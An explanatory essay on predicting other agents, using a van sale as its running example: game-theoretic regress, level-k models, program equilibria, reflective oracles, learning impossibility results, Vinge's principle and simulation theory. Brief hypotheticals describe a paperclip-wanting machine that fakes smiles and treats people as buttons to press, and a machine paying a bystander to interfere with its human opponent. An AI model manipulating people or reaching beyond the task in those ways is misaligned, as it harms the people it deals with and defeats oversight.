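The seller of the van may predict the buyer badly even if the two have exactly the same kind of mind and the seller knows what the buyer believes and wants. The buyer may be working out what the seller will do and changing plans accordingly. Or the buyer may be a much better negotiator, and a seller who uses their own mind as the model can only predict moves they could have thought of themselves.

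### The regress

The buyer and seller are 100 dollars apart and agree to settle the difference by playing matching pennies. Each secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, the buyer pays the extra 100 dollars, and if they differ, the seller gives it up. The seller wants to predict the buyer's coin, but the buyer's choice depends on what the buyer expects of the seller, which depends on what the buyer thinks the seller expects of the buyer, and so on without end.

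Unlimited intelligence doesn't help. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a case in which both players are programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If the seller's program is going to show heads, the buyer's program foresees this and shows tails. But then the seller's program should have foreseen that and shown tails too. Whichever definite choices they make, at least one program must have predicted wrongly. Neither program can predict the other by running it, because each would have to run the other in turn, and they would never finish. The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who concluded that such a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

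### How many steps people take

People escape the regress by stopping early, and a guessing game shows roughly where they stop. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If you expect the others to guess at random, you expect an average of 50 and guess 33. If you expect everyone else to reason that way, you guess 22, and after *k* steps you guess 50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*. This guess approaches 0 as *k* grows, and everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

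Almost nobody picks 0. Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) reported the original experiment, and according to *The p-beauty contest*, an online explanation of the game, guesses cluster around 33 and 22 in hundreds of replications. Level-k models describe this pattern by giving each player a level. Level-0 players guess at random, and players at each higher level assume that all the others are exactly one level below them.

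*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) assumes instead that each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. The number of reasoning steps follows a Poisson distribution, so the average number of steps determines how common each level is. An average of 1.5 fits the data from many games. The table shows the guessing game with that average.

| Steps of reasoning | Share of players | Guess in level-k model | Guess in cognitive hierarchy |
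|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, a two-step player assumes everyone else reasons fewer steps, and so considers only the players in the first two rows, in a ratio of 40 to 60. That player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, and guesses two-thirds of it. If everyone guessed according to the last column, the average would be 33.5 and the winning number 22.3, so someone who reasoned all the way to 0 would lose. Predicting these players well requires knowing where their reasoning stops, and reasoning further than they do makes the prediction worse.

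Someone who guesses 22 may still be able to reason more than two steps ahead. They may have worked out that the equilibrium is 0 and decided that the others wouldn't. Müller and Schwieren (2011) tracked players' eye movements and found that some guesses that looked like one or two steps of reasoning were not, and might be sophisticated responses to other people's limits.

Level-k models predict much less accurately when players have private information, or when they have less reason to match what others do (Shapiro, Shi and Zillante, 2009). A van sale involves plenty of private information, such as the most the buyer would pay. The seller can still reasonably assume that the buyer thinks only a step or two ahead, but shouldn't expect predictions as accurate as those in the guessing game.

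### Programs that run each other

Two programs that simulate each other can avoid an endless loop by stopping at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that Oesterheld designed in 2019 for the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With a small probability, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and does whatever that program does.

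When two of these programs are paired, the first may run the second, which may run another copy of the first, and so on. Each program has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating without running anything. If ε is 0.05, the chain averages 1/ε = 20 programs, and only about 5 per cent of chains exceed 60. The last program cooperates, so the one that ran it does too, and so on back to the start. The two programs therefore always cooperate with each other, while a program that always defects gets cooperation only one time in twenty.

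Earlier designs needed more from the opponent. One cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so even slightly different versions defect against each other. Another cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, which may be impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. Oesterheld's program only has to run its opponent, so it can handle an unfamiliar architecture as easily as a familiar one. It still needs the opponent's code, which nobody has for a human buyer.

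Stopping at random ends the regress in matching pennies too, but it doesn't produce a useful prediction. Suppose each program shows heads with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs the other program and gives the winning reply. Let *s* and *b* be the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's programs show heads. Then

*s* = 0.05 + 0.95*b*

*b* = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − *s*)

which gives about 0.53 for *s* and 0.50 for *b*. The seller's program nearly always runs the buyer's real code before choosing, and still wins only half the time, because the buyer's program draws fresh random numbers when it makes its actual choice.

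The method fails with three players. Each program must run two others, so with an ε of 0.05 every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the expected number of simulations grows exponentially. If a program runs just one opponent and that opponent defects, it can't determine whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to decide how deeply to simulate, then passes a shortened list to the programs it runs, so that they stop sooner. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs of this kind can't reach every outcome available to programs that compare each other's code.

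### Oracles that can answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues propose a more theoretical solution, called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

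This exception resolves the paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program's own output is more likely than not to be 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no can be right. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle has followed its rules.

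In matching pennies, each player can ask the oracle which side of the coin will pay better. The oracle randomizes its answers so that each player shows heads half the time. Neither side then pays better than the other, so both answers are correct. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one they play. Giving every player the same oracle assumes away much of the problem of predicting one another.

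### Learning to predict a player who is learning about you

The seller and the buyer might do better if they played matching pennies every day and learned from experience. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies repeated games in which each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses the best response. It proves that if the initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies, the players eventually predict one another accurately and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and it resembles the requirement that a Bayesian mixture give the true hypothesis a weight above zero.

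The grain of truth condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds. In an example from a 1996 working paper by John Nachbar, each player believes the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a coin, and gives each possibility some weight. Each player's best response is to choose either side on the first day and then assume the other will keep showing the same side.

Suppose the seller starts with heads and the buyer with tails. The seller, who wants to match, switches to tails and stays there. The buyer, who wants to differ and has just seen heads, sticks with tails. The seller then wins every day. The buyer has now seen heads once and then a long run of tails, which rules out both "always heads" and "always tails", and concludes that the seller is tossing a coin. Every reply does equally well against a coin-tosser, so the buyer sees no reason to change and keeps losing.

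Neither player considered the other's real strategy, which was to react to the first day and then stay put. Adding it to the list wouldn't solve the problem, because the best response to the longer list would be a still more complicated strategy. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997), the published version, proves a general form of this result for many repeated games. The theorem covers any list that treats players and actions alike and includes trivial variants of its strategies, such as the list of all strategies that fit in a program of a given length. If the players could learn to predict every strategy on the list, their best responses would not be on it. Nachbar concludes that nothing guarantees the grain of truth, though players might still have it by luck or because they started close to equilibrium.

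Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restrictions on beliefs or learning rules. They change the prizes in matching pennies from money to treats such as ice cream, so that neither player knows exactly how much the other values winning. A perfectly rational player will randomise only if both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same to them. If tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero. Both players therefore make definite choices and, as with the two programs, they can't both predict correctly.

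This argument applies to players who think only about the current round, but the theorem also covers patient players. The theorem concerns two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium involves randomising over all the actions. The players' payoffs must also differ slightly from the standard ones in ways that only they know. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other.

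These results are consistent with one another. Kalai and Lehrer assume that the players have a grain of truth, Nachbar argues that open-minded beliefs may not provide one, and Foster and Young describe games in which at least one player lacks one for almost every combination of private tastes.

Some sets of strategies include a player's best response to the belief that the other player is using a strategy from the same set. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until betrayed if that happens sooner, and to defect from then on. A player who is fairly sure that the other will start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, which is a strategy of the same kind.

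*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a far larger set, which contains every strategy that a computer program could follow and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. The players need to share a reflective oracle. A program can approximate this oracle as closely as you like, but it can't compute how close it has come. Foster and Young's theorem still holds, because it allows exceptions for a set of payoffs with probability zero, and the payoffs that a program can specify exactly form such a set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) presents an earlier version of the construction, which it describes as purely theoretical.

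Learning to predict another player is more feasible when the players' interests overlap. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players don't need to be able to learn every strategy in a given set, only those that would be optimal to play. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, where everyone gains by matching each other's choices. Selling a van is partly a coordination game, since both sides would usually prefer a sale to no sale. The seller can probably learn how a regular customer likes to do business, but may never learn to tell when the customer is bluffing.

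An outsider may find prediction easier than the players do. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as fixed probabilities and responds to them. In matching pennies, the overall frequency of heads approaches one half, as the equilibrium predicts, so each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a coin, though neither is. Nachbar adds that in some other games the players fall into cycles that they never notice but an outside analyst can easily see.

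### Vinge's principle

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well as it did by making that move yourself. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who ran into this problem when trying to write about a superhumanly intelligent character.

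The principle is a particular problem for self-emulation. When you put yourself in the place of a stronger chess player, you get the move you would have made. You could correct for different tastes or beliefs by changing the inputs, but that won't make your mind search deeper.

You can still have a well-founded opinion about who will win. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. You might give 60 per cent to the move you would play, 25 per cent to another that looks sensible, and divide the remaining 15 per cent among moves that look like blunders. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

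Over a 40-move game, RandomBlue will make about six moves that look like blunders to you, and many will be blunders. Deep Blue may surprise you just as often, but each time it has rated the surprising move above all the others, including the one you liked best, so you have probably overlooked something. Your list of probabilities doesn't include the connection between a move being good and Deep Blue choosing it.

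A reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't hold both opinions. It could multiply the move probabilities along every possible game and add up the probabilities of the games each side wins, and the same move probabilities would give both machines the same chance of winning. Nobody can do this for chess, so your opinion about the result comes from knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it. As you become more confident of an agent's ability, you become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final outcome, which Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty.

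Someone selling a van to a brilliant negotiator is in a similar position. They can expect to end up with a low price, even though they can't tell whether the buyer will flatter them, stall or walk out. If the buyer does something that seems foolish, such as praising the van before making an offer, the seller shouldn't assume it was a mistake.

### What remains predictable

Predicting the outcome requires knowing the agent's goal. Deep Blue's goal was easy to know because its programmers had built it to win at chess. Inferring a stronger agent's goal from its actions is harder than inferring an equal's. Inverse planning requires judging how well each action would serve each possible goal, and a weaker predictor can't always do that. The predictor may have to wait for the results and infer the goal from them.

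Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, lists other aspects of superhuman minds that people have thought predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics rule some possibilities out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects economic rationality to make some behaviour by competing agents predictable. We might also partly understand an alien machine without knowing its purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that it was carrying electricity efficiently.

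The principle doesn't apply to domains simple enough for the weaker agent to play perfectly. A person who knows the basic strategy for tic-tac-toe can hold a superintelligence to a draw. Similarly, a seller who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies will win half the time on average against any opponent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* warns that this holds only while the opponent is limited to moves in the game. The real world is far more complicated than tic-tac-toe, and a machine with internet access might pay a bystander to interfere with its human opponent.

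Another exception is a predictor with a copy of the agent. Anyone who can run Deep Blue's program from the same position, with the same settings, can find out what it will play, and can also play as well as Deep Blue. Arbital allows for this by limiting the principle to prediction without machine aid. A reader commenting on the entry objects that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and asks whether the machine is more intelligent or just faster. The difference hardly matters to someone who needs a prediction before the next move, because doing the calculations on paper would take far too long.

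Running a copy of a buyer who is modelling the seller brings back the regress, unless the copy stops somewhere.

An agent can make surprising moves without being more capable than its predictor. Arbital uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for any case in which the predictor can't foresee all of an agent's options. This can happen when a less capable agent searches among possibilities people rarely consider. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things are cases of this kind.

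In the strong form, the predictor wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. They know that river water can cool a house, but they don't know the physics that explains why this machine works. As in misspecification, the right hypothesis is missing from the predictor's list, and the predictor would give it almost no weight if somebody suggested it. If the buyer has such options, even the seller's forecast of the outcome becomes less certain, because the seller may be wrong about which outcomes are possible.

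### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turns the reasoning about Deep Blue into a short proof about superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. So nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know its goals.

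The proof refutes the assumption that a person can predict all the decisions, which shows only that the person must get some of them wrong, not how many or which. Someone could foresee 39 of a chess program's 40 moves in every game without contradicting the proof, and might still lose every game because of the move they missed. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible. The paper also suggests estimating the amount of surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence, but offers this as a simple heuristic and doesn't derive it from the proof.

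The inference from predicting an agent's decisions to being as smart as the agent also needs more support. It works for chess if the predictor can say what the program would do in any position, because the predictor can then play the same moves. A seller who can predict a superintelligent buyer's response to one offer doesn't gain that kind of general ability. The inference also does not account for a predictor who runs a copy of the agent, because the proof lacks Arbital's restriction on machine aid.

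Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, a result from computer science, as closely related. It states that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. But the theorem applies to programs regardless of their intelligence, and it doesn't rule out predicting a particular program.

The paper concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That would follow only if safety required foreseeing every action. Someone playing Deep Blue can't foresee its moves, but can be quite sure that it won't move a bishop like a knight, because the program generates only legal moves. The proof doesn't settle whether designers could find a comparable guarantee for a system acting in the open world.

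## Emulating an agent built differently from the predictor

A seller may find a purchasing program hard to predict even if it is no cleverer than the seller and takes no account of them, because it chooses by scoring vans and applying a price threshold, and the seller has never made a decision that way. An argument about a bridge forced simulation theorists to consider agents unlike themselves early on.

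### The suspension bridge

In 1987 Dennett described pretending to be a suspension bridge and wondering what to do when the wind blows. What you imagine depends on how much physics you know, and Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight. If they imagine being a two-ton bridge while a three-ton elephant walks across, they will imagine collapsing. A real two-ton bridge might hold the elephant, but they are relying on their own theory of bridges to predict what happens. Philosophers call this the collapse argument because it implies that simulation theory collapses into theory-theory.

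Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that the comparison fails for people. Imagining being a radically different system requires a theory of it, but someone who imagines being a similar system can run a similar process in themselves and see the result. Robins explains in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge* that Goldman calls this process-driven simulation and contrasts it with theory-driven simulation, which is what imagining being the bridge requires.

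Goldman defends using one's own mind to emulate other people by conceding Dennett's point about everything else. If Goldman is right, a seller who imagines being the purchasing program is like Dennett imagining being a bridge, and the prediction can be no better than the seller's theory of purchasing programs.

Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that even simulating another person takes some theory. If simulation works only between similar minds, anyone who simulates you must assume that you are similar to them, and that assumption is a small piece of psychological theory. Martin Davies and Tony Stone stated this assumption as the Me-You Principle: other things being equal, your mental life in a given situation would be like mine in the same situation.

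One answer is that a simulation can depend on similarity without the simulator believing in it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure without any knowledge of chemistry. Many simulationists, including Goldman, prefer to accept the principle and argue that it only gives a reason to simulate, while the simulation still has to produce the prediction. Robins thinks the collapse happens anyway, because every version of simulation theory ends with attributing mental states to someone, and that takes tacit psychological knowledge.

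The salt answer is a convincing account of what people do. Human minds were alike long before anyone thought about it, so people could rely on the similarity without knowing that they did. But the answer doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a simulation of a machine. The seller can imagine what the purchasing program will do as readily as what a human buyer will do, and the prediction will feel just as plausible. When the architecture is unfamiliar, the predictor needs evidence for Jackson's assumption.

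Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, describes another way simulation theory and theory theory could turn out to be the same. If you could unhook your heart and give it pretend inputs, you could use it to predict other people's hearts. When you heard that a friend had climbed three flights of stairs, you would feel a slight flutter and the answer "120 beats per minute" would come to mind. The size, layout and muscle of your heart would each affect a whole class of such answers, just as each axiom in a theory of hearts would. By Davies's test for tacit knowledge, you would have a tacit theory of hearts just by having a heart you could use this way. Heal adds that this theory is better than the usual kind, since you can't forget part of it and it is bound to be true of any heart like yours. The same would be true of an unhooked mind, or of a spare one you carried around to experiment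 on.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols proposed that a prediction comes from a theory if the information behind it is stored outside the system that makes your own decisions. A spare mind would then be a theory, even if it always gave the same answers as your own mind, which would not be one. A surrogate model such as ToMnet would presumably be a theory too, although nobody can write down its laws. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on this definition, and prediction certainly doesn't. The seller needs something whose answers change when the counterparty's would, whether that is a list of laws, a trained network or the seller's own mind.

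### Which steps carry over

Heal thinks the dispute is better understood as one about abilities. To work out what you will conclude about bank rates, I have to think about bank rates. On this view, the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about the subjects of those thoughts, and there may be no theory humans could know that could replace it.

In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) note that if Stich wants to predict what Nichols will get when adding 123, 456 and 789, the obvious method is to do the sum himself. He could predict what a pocket calculator will display the same way, though its architecture is nothing like a person's. The method works because Nichols and the calculator are both likely to get the one right answer. It won't predict that Nichols will forget to carry a ten, or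 that a calculator with a three-digit display will show an error.

Heal limits simulation in the same way. The process being simulated must start from something with content, such as a belief or a desire, and lead rationally or intelligibly to something else with content. This includes ordering sushi but excludes the effects of a drug.

Stich and Nichols point out that you could still predict the drug's effect by taking it yourself. The Stanford entry doesn't count this as mental simulation, but it works well for anyone with a similar body. It doesn't work when the substrates differ, so the seller can't find out how an overheating processor affects the purchasing program by raising their own body temperature.

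It is harder to say which steps are rational. Heal includes some that a logician wouldn't approve of, because people rely on short cuts and habits, and simulation seems to cope with many of these. Stich and Nichols object that a boundary this flexible can fit any result. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1982) asked participants about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late for their flights. One flight left on time, and the other was delayed and left five minutes ago. Ninety-six per cent said that the traveller who had only just missed the flight would be more upset. They are probably right, although the travellers are equally stranded and neither could have done anything about it.

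People are worse at predicting some other quirks. Ellen Langer found in 1975 that people who chose their own lottery ticket wanted more money for it than people who were given one. Observers who watched a video of someone choosing a ticket did not predict a higher price than observers who watched the same person being handed one. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler (1995) showed people a mug and asked what they would sell it for if they owned it. When the same people were given a mug shortly afterwards, they asked for more than they had predicted.

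Heal says simulation fails to predict people's reactions in the ticket and mug cases because those reactions aren't rational. Stich and Nichols can't see what makes these reactions less rational than the traveller's annoyance. They suspect Heal's rule amounts to "If we can predict it, it's rational enough; otherwise it isn't." They agree that simulation has limits but wouldn't define those limits by rationality. Some mental mechanisms respond to imagined situations and others only to real ones, and psychologists have to find out which are which.

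Their version is probably better for people predicting people. You can foresee the traveller's annoyance because you would feel it too, so self-emulation can cover any shared quirk that imagination can trigger. But a scheduling program has no reason to mind missing a slot by five minutes more than missing it by thirty. When the architectures differ, Heal's boundary is a better guide, because the predictor has no general reason to expect the other agent to share any steps except those that its beliefs and goals justify. Even then, the agent has to reason well enough to take them.

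It may also be easier to simulate what an agent will conclude than what it will do. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) finds little risk that simulating someone's reasoning about facts depends on a tacit psychological theory, but a very great risk for reasoning about what to do, if David Hume was right about how desires motivate action. In the van sale, the seller can work out from the service history what the purchasing program should conclude about the engine, but has to be told the program's goals.

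When a prediction fails, the seller could correct the inputs to the simulation, as in Gordon's version of simulation theory. That could fix mistakes about what the program knows, but it wouldn't account for the program planning differently from a human, because the seller would still be feeding the corrected inputs into a human planning system.

### Running another machine's program

In principle, a predictor can emulate an agent built differently from itself. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can read a description of any other machine and do what that machine would do. An ordinary computer is universal except that its memory is limited, and a patient person with a pencil and enough paper can also act as a universal machine. If a computation can reproduce an agent's behaviour, a universal machine can emulate that agent, whatever the agent is made of and however its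 processing is organised.

The predictor first has to obtain the agent's program. The purchasing program's owner is unlikely to hand over the code, and nobody knows how to copy a human buyer's program. *Questioning Computationalism*, an online essay, discusses whether a brain has a program that can be separated from its body. In its main example, someone in bed adjusts the blankets and the window to stay comfortable, while an alien computer scans the person and the room and runs a perfect simulation of both. The simulated person keeps adjusting simulated blankets, unaware that their survival now depends on keeping the computer cool.

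This is a problem for the simulated person but not for a predictor, who only wants the copy to do what the original would do. Telling the copy the truth would be a problem for the predictor, because the copy would then act on information that the original doesn't have.

The essay also argues that faithful emulation requires more than people expect. Emulating an old games console takes much more powerful hardware than the console itself had. An artificial neuron that exactly replaced a real one would have to match its metabolism, rewiring and firing. Engineers deliberately keep software independent of the chips' details, but nobody designed brains that way, and their processes at different levels affect one another. Late in life, Dennett suggested that neurons' competition for energy might be essential to intelligence. The essay replies that programmers can simulate competition too. That seems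 right in principle, but an exact emulation of a person might then need far more detail than one of a purchasing program.

Running the program also takes time. In 1966 Hennie and Stearns proved that a universal Turing machine needs only on the order of *T* log *T* steps to carry out *T* steps of another machine. If a counterparty takes a trillion steps to reach a decision, log₂ *T* is about 40, so the emulation takes some multiple of 40 trillion steps. A fast computer might finish before the next offer, but a person working with a pencil at one step per second would need more than 30,000 years for just the original trillion steps.

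Exact emulation is often unnecessary, though. The purchasing program may make millions of comparisons before it sets its threshold, but a seller who knows the threshold doesn't need to repeat them.

### What an unfamiliar architecture costs in evidence

A seller who can't obtain the program has to infer it from the counterparty's behaviour. An ideal predictor would consider every possible program and give each one a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is its length in bits. But the length of a procedure can depend on the machine it is written for. A program for scoring vans might take a few lines on a computer with a built-in command for sorting lists, and many more on one without it.

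The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov discovered independently in the 1960s, limits the difference. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

K*ᵤ*(*x*) ≤ K*ᵥ*(*x*) + *c*

Here K*ᵤ*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* on machine *U*, and K*ᵥ*(*x*) is the same for *V*. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets *U* run programs written for *V*. It doesn't depend on *x*, because the same interpreter works for every program written for *V*.

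This can be combined with the limit on a Bayesian mixture's mistakes. If the true hypothesis starts with weight *w*, the mixture's total expected excess log loss is at most ln(1/*w*). Let *U* be the predictor's machine and *V* the counterparty's. If the counterparty's program is *L* bits long on *V*, it is at most *L* + *c* bits long on *U*. Its weight is then at least 2 to the power −(*L* + *c*), so the total expected excess log loss is at most (*L* + *c*) × ln 2.

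If the predictor needs a 10,000-bit interpreter, the limit rises by 10,000 × 0.693, or about 6,900 nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural. A predictor would lose the same amount by giving even odds on 10,000 outcomes that a better-informed predictor knew for certain. A human predicting another human presumably needs only a very short interpreter, which restates Yudkowsky's argument that your own brain makes a good first hypothesis about someone else's. The increase also applies only once per architecture. After learning to predict one purchasing program, the seller could reuse the interpreter for the next program of the same design.

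The 6,900 nats is an upper limit, and the actual loss could be much smaller because the mixture also contains simple hypotheses that are only roughly right. Suppose a 50-bit rule, such as "accepts anything under 9,000 dollars", loses 0.1 nats more per prediction than the exact program would. The mixture then loses at most about 35 nats plus 0.1 per prediction relative to the exact program, which is below 6,900 for roughly the first 69,000 predictions, more than any seller will make about one buyer.

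The theorem also describes an ideal predictor that no computer could implement. It ignores running time and assumes that the hypothesis class contains every program. A real predictor that can't represent the counterparty's program is misspecified, so the guarantee doesn't apply, however short the interpreter would be.

### Keeping the model separate from oneself

A person can emulate another machine on paper, but can't turn their own brain into one. Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* gives the example of someone in a dark room, who can't temporarily use their visual cortex to hear better. A program on an ordinary computer can stop processing images, use that computing power for sound, and switch back afterwards. So a machine predicting a person doesn't have to put its own mind into a similar state. It can run a separate model of the person, using different algorithms from its own if those suit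 a human better.

This gives the machine an advantage over a person trying to predict it, because it can keep its own goals out of the model and so avoid egocentric errors. It also doesn't need to feel anything. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and has to deal with people to get them. It could learn how people react and put on a smile when that helps, treating them as machines with buttons to press.

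But a machine with room for a separate model still has to acquire one. Yudkowsky thought people must use their own brains as models because minds are too complicated to work out from scratch, and a machine faces the same complexity. It would need to learn the model from data about people, much as language models learn to portray human characters from text.

Yudkowsky limits the claim to machines with something like a modern programming architecture. A neural network with fixed weights can't rearrange itself at will any more than a brain can, although it may be able to write another program and run it. A seller with a laptop can do that too, and can build a model of the purchasing program that has nothing in common with the seller's mind. The advantage therefore belongs to any predictor with a programmable device, whether the predictor is a person or a machine.

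### What to use instead

Suppose the purchasing program has only ever bought vans outright, and the seller wants to predict how it will respond to a lease offer. Imagining being the program won't help much, but the seller can use other methods.

One option is to use an explicit theory of how the program works. If the seller has read that such programs compare vans by their cost per mile over five years, the seller can make a prediction by working out that cost for the lease. You can replace one planning rule with another in an explicit theory, which you can't do in your own planning system. As in the elephant example, the danger is that any mistake in the theory will carry over to the prediction.

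A predictor who uses a theory can still attribute their own beliefs to the other agent. In an example from Stich and Nichols, Nichols uses a theory of reasoning to predict whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died. The answer depends on whether Stich knows that Al Gore is vice-president. The two have never discussed this, so Nichols assumes that Stich shares his beliefs. The seller can likewise assume that the purchasing program has the right price for diesel, even if the program uses that price very differently than the seller would.

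The seller could build a surrogate model without understanding how the program works, by training a network on thousands of the program's past decisions, much as Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on the behaviour of other agents. The network might predict ordinary purchases very accurately. But none of those past decisions involved a lease, and a network that has only learned to match them may give a confident and badly wrong prediction about a lease.

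The seller could also reason from the program's goal. A program built to save its owner money should take the lease if that is cheaper, whatever its architecture. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and it is the best of these methods for a new situation if the program is good at pursuing its goal. But the seller couldn't use it to foresee that the program will reject a lease because the programmer never thought of leases and the box for the purchase price is empty.

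Inspecting the program could reveal that, since anyone who can read the code can find the line that deals with an empty box. A large neural network has no such line, so researchers look for patterns in its internal activity that correspond to what it represents. In an imaginary dialogue in *Questioning Computationalism*, one speaker objects that without a theory of what it is for a network to believe something, nobody can check that a tool for reading its beliefs is reading them correctly. The other answers that people rely on indirect evidence all the time. For prediction, at least, the tool can be tested against what the network does. If the tool indicates that the network believes the lease is more expensive, the network should turn the lease down.

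These methods fail for different reasons, so a seller who can use two of them learns something when their predictions differ. If the agent's goal favours the lease but its code would make it reject the lease, the seller should rely on the code and rewrite the offer as a purchase.

### Whether different minds learn the same concepts

All of these methods are easier if the counterparty has concepts similar to the predictor's. For example, a theory of the purchasing program is much simpler to state if the program has something like the concept of a worn clutch.

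Minsky (1985) argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that even aliens would share many of our concepts. All minds have limited time, space and materials, and Minsky thinks they need ideas such as objects, causes and goals to manage them. For example, the features of a scene with 50 features can combine in about a quadrillion ways. A mind that didn't group some of them into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience.

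Minsky's other argument is that useful simple ideas are sparse, meaning that anything similar to one of them is either identical to it or far more complicated. With a student, Daniel Bobrow, Minsky set out to run every possible Turing machine, starting with the simplest. Of the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. All the rest repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will discover the same arithmetic as ours.

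Minsky admits that these arguments are very weak and may apply only to the early stages of a mind's development. Arithmetic is an especially favourable case, because removing the number 4 would break the rest of arithmetic, while a bargain can be defined in many slightly different ways. The order in which the simplest machines appear also depends on the notation used to describe them. The invariance theorem's constant matters little for long programs, but it can easily exceed the length of the tiny programs in Minsky's experiment.

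The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI researcher John Wentworth, extends the idea to everyday concepts. It holds that the structure of the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so very different minds will learn them. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem about when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions about their observations but explain them with different hidden variables.

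Suppose the observations are a test drive and a mechanic's report. One agent has a variable *A* that accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so anyone who knows *A* learns nothing more about the report from the drive. The other agent has a variable *B*, perhaps whether the gearbox is worn, that can be determined from either observation alone. By the theorem, *B* must be a function of *A*. This is because, once *A* is known, the drive and the report are independent, yet both give the same value for *B*. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so *A* must determine *B*.

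Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. They don't establish how many of the concepts that agents use meet the conditions. The concept of a worn gearbox might well meet them, but the concept of a bargain probably doesn't, since whether the van is a bargain depends on who is buying.

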